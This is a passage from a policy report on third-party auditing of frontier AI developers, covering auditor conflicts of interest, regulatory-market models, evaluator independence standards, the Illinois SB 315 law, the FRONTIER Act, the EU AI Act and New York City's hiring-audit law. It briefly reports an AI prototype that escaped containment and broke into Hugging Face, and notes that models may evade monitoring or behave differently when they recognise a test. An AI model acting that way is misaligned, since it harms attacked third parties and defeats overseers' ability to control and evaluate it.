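There are far fewer AI auditors than garages, so we can infer little about AI auditing from the size of this effect. The finding about new entrants is more relevant. The accord's deadline of 31 December 2026 gives six companies reason to hire auditors quickly, and consulting firms with no record in this field have reason to offer their services. An established assessor such as METR can turn down bad terms because donors pay its costs, but a newcomer that needs its first client may accept them.

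### Private regulators that compete

Some of the best-known proposals for governing AI rely on competition among auditors, even though it may encourage leniency. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. A government would decide what results it wants, such as a limit on some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could have the power to demand audits, impose fines or stop a company from operating.

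Hadfield and Clark argue that governments know too little about AI and move too slowly to write detailed rules. Private regulators that compete for business would have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to detect danger. The government would judge them by their results and would still need to monitor the industry itself.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of such a market to study how a government should reward the regulators. In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, which cost it 1 unit more. A regulator that does catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one that doesn't never catches it. The companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to take precautions.

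Under a "bounty", the government pays the regulator 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" scheme, it pays the same amount regardless, but takes the money back if it later finds the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows the regulator's profit in two cases.

| What the companies do | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
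|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Bounties fail because they pay a regulator only for catching careless companies. Companies are careful when they face a good regulator, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops investing in good tests, and the companies become careless again. Under the vigilant scheme, a good regulator keeps its payment when the companies are careful, while a poor one has to give the money back.

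If good tests cost c more than poor ones, and a poor regulator catches an unsafe company with probability p, the payment must be greater than c/(1 − p²). This threshold is c when p is zero and about 1.33c when p is one half.

The vigilant scheme can also fail. If companies always take precautions, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, as the bottom row shows. Regulators can then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour may return. If companies are careless whatever the regulator does, payments of 1.2 units are too small to make good tests worthwhile.

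Bova and colleagues also compared these markets with government testing. Government testing deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it more often slowed companies when the risk was too small to justify the delay. This drawback matters less when more of the harm falls on outsiders. Once the harm to others reached a fifth of the benefit to society of having the technology sooner, the case for strict testing became much stronger.

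The model gives reason to avoid some natural ways of rewarding AI auditors. An auditor that wins fame and donations only when it exposes a scandal is in effect working for a bounty, and it may lose support just when its work has made companies careful. Bova and colleagues add that bounties could tempt regulators to exaggerate.

But the model has 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by copying whoever is doing best, which is quite different from a market with six developers and a handful of assessors. The government also needs some way to discover what the regulators missed. The model leaves out the main worry about companies paying regulators directly. Bova and colleagues expect that, if the market sets the price, companies will probably pay more to regulators that judge them more favourably.

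Weil objects to independent verification organizations, the form of AI safety auditing that American lawmakers have taken up, mainly because he expects competition for developers' business to favour the most lenient ones. He says this happened among rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

According to Weil, supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of any organisation that grades too leniently. He answers that the government would need expertise to second-guess the verifiers, who were hired because it lacked that expertise.

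Weil is right that somebody has to check the auditors, but he probably overstates how much expertise this takes. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the rechecks, which covered only a fifth of the readings at the reformed plants. A government could similarly pay one AI assessor to repeat a sample of another's tests, and would need only enough expertise to choose the sample and understand the results. Hadfield and Clark never claimed that the government would need no expertise. This arrangement is weaker if the field is small. If only five organisations can do the work, each will know that the one it criticises this year may recheck its own audit next year.

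### The AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard

Evaluators have written their own rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI systems and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

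In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asking all frontier developers to bring in several evaluation organisations that keep full editorial control. It also asked that no frontier developer own or govern these organisations or do other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward depend on what they find.

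A flat fee meets that last condition, but an evaluator can still hope for another contract. In the earlier example, the auditor's fee did not depend on its findings, but it kept quiet because it wanted the client to come back.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critiques of the Forum, thinks its members are much less independent than they claim. In November, he mapped their links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if oil companies and their evaluators had the same links.

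People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. His reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), appeared on 3 December and argues that the standard has serious gaps:

- **Past and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It does not ask about jobs they have just left or hope to get. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months.
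- **Competitors.** AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's rival from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any stake the rival holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may soften its findings because it wants the developer to invite it back, and the standard cannot prevent this.
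- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

Two of his examples involve METR. Someone who worked on its recent assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist still recorded that nobody worked for the company. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but that report's checklist does not mention his old job.

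Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR had told readers about a conflict that the checklist missed. He also quotes with approval METR's broader test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. This test can catch conflicts that a long checklist leaves out, but the evaluator has to apply it to itself.

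He expects defenders to say that some of the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds about the companies. He replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. The Gujarat results support his point, since the same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed.

Such links are not evidence that a particular report was biased, and it is unclear which way they would bias it. Officials in the Trump administration distrust the same organisations because they suspect them of wanting to slow AI down. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and fears human extinction has reasons to want either a favourable or an unfavourable report.

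The gap in the rules on employment seems the most serious and is one of the easiest to close. Evaluators could disclose any work for a developer or its rivals in the past four years, and any job talks in progress. Banning people with such ties would exclude many of those who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. For similar problems in medicine, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with ties to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on recommendations related to those ties.

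No rule about staff or shareholdings solves the problem of future access, because the developer still decides whom to let in.

### Who else could pay

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most of the large American developers support embedded evaluators, but that nobody has settled who should fund them. The table compares the main options, and its last column covers harm to third parties.

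| Who pays | Who would probably choose the auditor | What the payer most wants to know | Main weakness for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Whether it can reassure customers and the public | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Customers | Large customers | Whether the product works safely for them | They have little reason to ask about harm to others |
| An insurer | The insurer | How much it may have to pay in claims | It ignores harm that never leads to a claim, or that exceeds the cover |
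| Donors | The assessor and the developer, by agreement | Whatever the donors worry about | The developer can refuse access |
| The government, from taxes | A public body | Whether the public is safe | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Developers, through a compulsory levy | A regulator or an independent board | Whether the public is safe | Developers may lobby to weaken the body that runs it |

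Customers have less reason than developers to want a flattering report, but they also have a stake in the result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings can lean towards what the paying investors want, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. A bank that has spent two years building services on one model might not welcome an audit that forced the developer to withdraw that model.

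A levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. The developers would still pay for audits of their own systems, but none of them could reward or punish an auditor. If six developers each paid $1.2 million a year, the levy would cover a moderate audit of each and leave $1.2 million for another team to repeat a fifth of the work. This assumes an audit costs about $1 million, the lower end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues. The Gujarat pool paid auditors nearly twice the going rate, so a realistic levy might have to be higher.

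With so few auditors, completely random assignment would sometimes send a biosecurity specialist to examine a company's network. A board could instead draw at random from auditors who are qualified for each risk and have no recent ties to the developer, though that might leave only one or two auditors for some risks.

Developers could set up such a pool voluntarily, but they would have to give up the choice of auditor, which even Anthropic kept when it invited METR in. A developer could also leave the pool after its first bad report. To prevent that, someone would need the power to collect the levy and to make a developer admit an auditor it did not choose.

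## What mandatory audit laws and bills require

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American law that requires AI developers to hire outside auditors. From 2028, large developers will need an audit every year, even if no customer, insurer or investor wants one. The developers will still hire the auditors themselves, so the conflict of interest remains.

### Illinois and New York

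The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), applies to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, which would include prototypes like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

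*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's yearly audit as a check on the developer's compliance. This makes it a compliance audit, which tests a developer only against its own promises. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and the publication of results.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce it. People harmed by a developer that skipped its audit cannot sue under the act, and would have to rely on those officials or bring an ordinary negligence claim.

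An audit required by Illinois can protect people elsewhere, because developers sell the same models across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since their laws are so similar. The main difference is the audit, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

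New York's RAISE Act once included an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the amended act as one of several laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. New York officials will receive developers' accounts of their safety work that no outsider has checked. Unless Congress overrides the Illinois law, this will matter less once the Illinois audits begin, because most of the same companies will need one.

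### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would require two kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

A developer counts as "large" if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor must be competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

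The auditor would see unredacted records and talk to staff, although the developer could ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must cover any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Officials at the Department of Commerce would get an unredacted copy.

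A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for every framework, so these audits would test developers against more than their own commitments. But a framework only has to identify the risk thresholds that the developer uses. Unless the federal requirements limit those thresholds, a developer could set them high and still pass the audit.

A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same three years. That probably includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Very large developers would need both the yearly compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, in which an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary judges whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The assessment includes models that a developer uses only internally.

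At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. Most voluntary arrangements allow such requests. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that is enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

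Outside that emergency, the bill does not itself require a developer to make the repairs an IVO recommends. The developer must describe its plans, and a false description could cost it up to $1 million a day. But if the developer truthfully replied that it would do nothing, the IVO could only record its disagreement, unless the Under Secretary's regulations went further.

The audits would also take time to begin. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, developers would have until March 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors. The Under Secretary would have until late August 2027 to write the licensing rules. Even if the first IVO got its licence on the day of that deadline, very large developers could wait until August 2028 to hire one.

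### Would the IVOs be tough enough?

The developer would choose a licensed IVO and, since it "retains" the IVO, would presumably pay it. The same arrangement made auditors in Gujarat unreliable, but the bill has some protections that Gujarat's original system lacked in practice.

The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one, much as engineering colleges rechecked the pollution readings. An IVO could lose its licence if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that was ignored. This gives an IVO good reason to report faults, at least if the government is likely to discover the ones it omits.

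Other parts of the bill weaken that incentive. An IVO would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost its data in a catastrophic cyberattack could not sue the IVO.

Immunity has some justification, because no IVO could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe and the fear of lawsuits might keep good assessors out of a field that already has too few. But partial liability, for example up to the value of an IVO's insurance, would leave it with something to lose besides its licence.

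The bill would also let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. This would help because different organisations have expertise in different risks, such as biological weapons and rogue agents. Congress's auditors would report each year on the number of IVOs and how independent they were from the industry.

### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

IVOs would have to judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

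This standard would benefit third parties because an IVO would have to count deaths and damage among people who have never used the model. The standard would be the same whether the developer would pay for 1% of a catastrophe's costs or all of them.

The standard is still much weaker than the usual economic one, which requires every safeguard worth its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth $60 billion a year to society and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, far less than the benefit, so the model passes. An extra safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the developer could pass without it. The model would pass with any yearly risk below 6%.

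The bill would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. A model that earns its users $60 billion and imposes $50 billion of expected harm on third parties would pass. The IVO would have to estimate both figures, and much of the evidence on benefits would come from the developer.

The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments. A requirement to adopt every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs would close most of this gap.

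### Which harms count as catastrophic

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must pass a test of size and a test of kind. It must be a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- helped someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with help that is not publicly available;
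- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The table applies these tests to harms to third parties that have already occurred or that worry AI developers.

| Harm to third parties | Large enough? | Right kind? |
|---|---|---|
| A biological attack planned with a model's help | Probably | Yes, unless the same help is publicly available |
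| An AI agent that breaks into another company by itself | Only in the worst cases | Yes |
| A mass shooting by a chatbot user, with eight victims killed, as in Tumbler Ridge | No | No, a person carried it out with ordinary weapons |
| Fraud by a criminal who uses a chatbot | Rarely, since each fraud is usually a separate incident | No, a person directs it |
| Hiring software that rejects good applicants because of their sex | No | No |
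| Fake sexual images of a real person | No | No |

An auditor would look at what could happen as well as what did, so the size test is less of an obstacle for the break-ins than it seems. The attack on Hugging Face probably did far less than $1 billion of damage, but the same failure of containment could let a model into the network of a hospital or power company, so an IVO would have good reason to examine the failure.

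The bill also requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whatever the damage, to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of learning of it. The report would be confidential, and the developer would not have to notify the company attacked by its model.

The bill would give developers no new reason to buy an audit for the harms in the last four rows. Most people suing AI developers today were harmed in ways the bill does not cover. They would keep their existing rights, because the bill leaves general laws such as negligence in place and lets states regulate the businesses that use AI.

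Leaving smaller harms to liability does little for victims of fraud or hiring discrimination who can't tell which system harmed them, though the bill's drafters may have had good reasons for it. Illinois's act leaves a similar gap. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act is modelled largely on California's law. California's threshold is also more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

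### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Trahan is rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and might have blocked the Illinois audits. On 19 November she published a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

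*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Customers have almost no reason to ask about these audits, because recursive self-improvement happens before there is a product to buy. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

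Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so she may not need Republican votes in the House. She would still need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto, and he prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

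Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He has already introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. He introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would not have covered that attack because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

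Anthropic has also been circulating a bill. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first and the courts would then review the final order. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that part.

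Not requiring licences would let more evaluators into a small field. A lenient evaluator would also have no licence to lose, so it would depend even more on its reputation with the developers who hire it.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prefers government review to review by private auditors. Officials do not need a developer's repeat business, so they have less reason to be lenient. But the government would have to hire the same scarce experts as everyone else, and a new administration could tell its reviewers to look less closely.

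### External evaluation in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and reduce the risks, but the act does not require them to hire an outside auditor. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a way of showing that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched in good time and found no qualified evaluator.

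The second exception matters because the field is small. It lets a developer avoid outside evaluation when no suitable evaluator is available, and the developer has no duty to help create more. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the act, but can try to do so in another way.

The code also calls only for outside evaluations, not for an outside audit of the company. The developer reports the results to the European AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

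However, European rules cover more kinds of harm. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Its code of practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, so it does not depend entirely on evaluators the developer chose.

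Hiring software falls under a different part of the act, on "high-risk" systems, and its suppliers mostly assess their own compliance. The act therefore gives rejected applicants in Europe legal protection but usually doesn't require an outside audit of the software.

### Models that fall below the computing threshold

The FRONTIER Act applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Illinois also uses a computing threshold, and the California law it follows sets the threshold at 10²⁶ as well. Lawmakers like this measure because developers know before training starts roughly how much computing power they will use, and small companies can be sure the law does not apply to them.

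A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may also leave out most of the models people are worried about. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* adds that some of these models advanced the frontier.

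The FRONTIER Act would probably still apply to Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started training, a single model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above it. But Anthropic's framework would need to cover only the models above the threshold. An auditor could find that Anthropic had fully followed its framework without examining the Claude models that most customers and most attackers were using. The Illinois act has the same weakness if it uses California's figure. A developer that kept all its models below the threshold would then need no audit under either text.

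The FRONTIER Act counts computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages. But it does not account for better training methods, which produce the same abilities with less computing power. If methods became three times as efficient every year, for example, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ a year later. Developers could then train an equally dangerous model below the threshold before Illinois required its first audit.

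Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. This would help if computing became so cheap that the law covered harmless models, but not if dangerous models came to need less computing. The European threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change it or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

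Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit how far developers could lower "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Kaplan replied that later training can greatly improve a model without changing this loss. A limit on loss would have restricted OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of abilities, before o3, which had a loss of 0.902 but scored 149.

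He would rather regulate models by what they can do once trained, test whether they can evade monitoring, and have auditors work inside the company. What a model can do is closer to what third parties need protection from. But a developer would have to test a model before it knew whether the law applied, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by using the spending thresholds alone. Any company that spent $10 billion on AI in three years would then have all its models audited, however efficiently it had trained them.

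### Developers too small to audit

The revenue tests leave out other developers. Illinois exempts any company with revenue of $500 million or less. The FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold, but it covers only companies that also meet a spending threshold. A research company that had spent $3 billion on a very capable model and sold nothing would need no audit under either measure, although its model's escape would be just as dangerous to outsiders as the escape of a covered company's model.

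Small developers are also more likely to be judgment-proof, so exempting them from audits removes a second protection where liability is already weak.

An audit would add little to the spending of companies at these sizes, although cost is the usual reason for an exemption. A company just above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a large company would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, and a light audit, at the cost Brundage and colleagues estimated, would add less than 0.2% to that. An audit would take a larger share of the budget of a university group or a start-up with a few employees, but few of them can afford to train a frontier model.

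### Rules for one company in a supply chain

Frontier audit rules apply to the company that trains the model. Other rules, such as New York's on bias audits in hiring, apply to businesses that use AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how a safety rule for one of these companies affects the other's efforts.

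In its simplest version, a developer first brings a system to a safety level β₀. A specialist, such as a company that turns the system into a medical product, then raises it to β₁. Safer products bring in more revenue, rβ₁, of which the developer gets a share δ. Each company's costs rise with the square of its own effort, so their profits are:

- developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

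Here c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. The table shows what happens if r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
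| Developer's system must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer's system must reach 0.50 and the product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows the "backfiring" in the paper's title. Without a rule, the product would have reached a safety level of 0.50. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the work to the specialist, so the product becomes less safe even though the specialist obeys the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire whenever the two companies share revenue. A rule cannot backfire if it requires at least the safety level the companies would have reached without it.

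Legal rules that bind both companies work best, and in this example they also raise both companies' profits. Without such rules, neither company can trust the other to keep a promise to do more, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act require audits of developers, and in the model, rules for developers show no sign of backfiring. A state that relied only on weak rules for employers or hospitals would face more risk of that. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate those businesses, so the two kinds of rule could be combined.

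The model's main limitation for third parties is its assumption that safety always brings in revenue. Buyers will pay more for a medical product that gives fewer wrong answers, but hardly any more for one that is less useful to terrorists. Without a rule, neither company would do much to prevent that misuse, so a weak rule would displace little voluntary effort. The danger that a weak rule will backfire is therefore greater for risks that buyers share with outsiders than for risks that only outsiders bear.

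*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a similar chain and finds that competition between the businesses that use a model generally increases spending on safety. Here too, the pressure comes from costs that those businesses bear themselves. The paper also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work as long as fines are high enough, while Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for breaking the rules. Both results would be weaker if a developer could pass an audit without being safe.

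### How the requirements compare

The table covers the laws and the main federal bill as they stood in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act entries follow the text introduced in July.

| Law or bill | Who must be checked | Standard | Who checks, and who pays | Who sees the result | Third-party harms covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance, mainly with the developer's own framework | An outside auditor hired by the developer | Subject to the act's publication rules | Catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 |
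| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit required | – | – | – | – | Law, without its original audit duty |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | An outside auditor chosen and paid by the developer | Commerce Department in full; public with redactions | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | In committee; under revision |
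| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Adequacy: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed IVO chosen, and presumably paid, by the developer | Commerce Department in full; public with redactions | The same, including from internal use | In committee; under revision |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk; external evaluation for those that sign the code | Whether systemic risks are acceptable | External evaluators appointed by the developer; the Commission can also evaluate | European AI Office; public may get a summary | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and other large-scale harm | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

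## How mandatory audits have worked in practice

The first compulsory audits under the Illinois law are still more than a year away, so evidence on how mandates work must come from other fields. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union (EU) requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year. Both rules created demand for audits that the buyers had little reason to want for themselves, but it is much less clear whether the audits protected anyone.

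### Hiring software in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Asian applicants, the "impact ratio" for Asian applicants is 30/40, or 0.75. By a common federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a very low ratio and keep using the software unless another law prohibits it.

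For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

Nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. The law covers only employers that rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a human decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The laws and bills on frontier AI mostly avoid this problem, because a developer's revenue and computing power are easier to verify than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

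Even an employer that has paid for an audit may lose less money by hiding a bad result. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer with a bad result expects a 5% chance of the full year's fine if it doesn't post the result. Its expected cost is about $27,000. If posting the result adds a 5% chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case, the expected cost of posting is $100,000, so the employer doesn't post it.

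Some employers seem to have reasoned this way. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), had clients that paid for an audit and then did not post it. Auditors also thought that many products on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in posted audits were that low. Applicants cannot treat a missing audit as a bad sign, because the employer may not use such software at all.

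For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, posted by 31 organisations, including some software vendors. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits, but the law did reveal some possible discrimination.

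The audits often lacked the data to show how much selection rates differed by race or sex. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose software selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women and all rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in this kind of worst case. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

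Auditors may also use test data when an employer has too few real applicants. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores show nothing about how the software treats real people.

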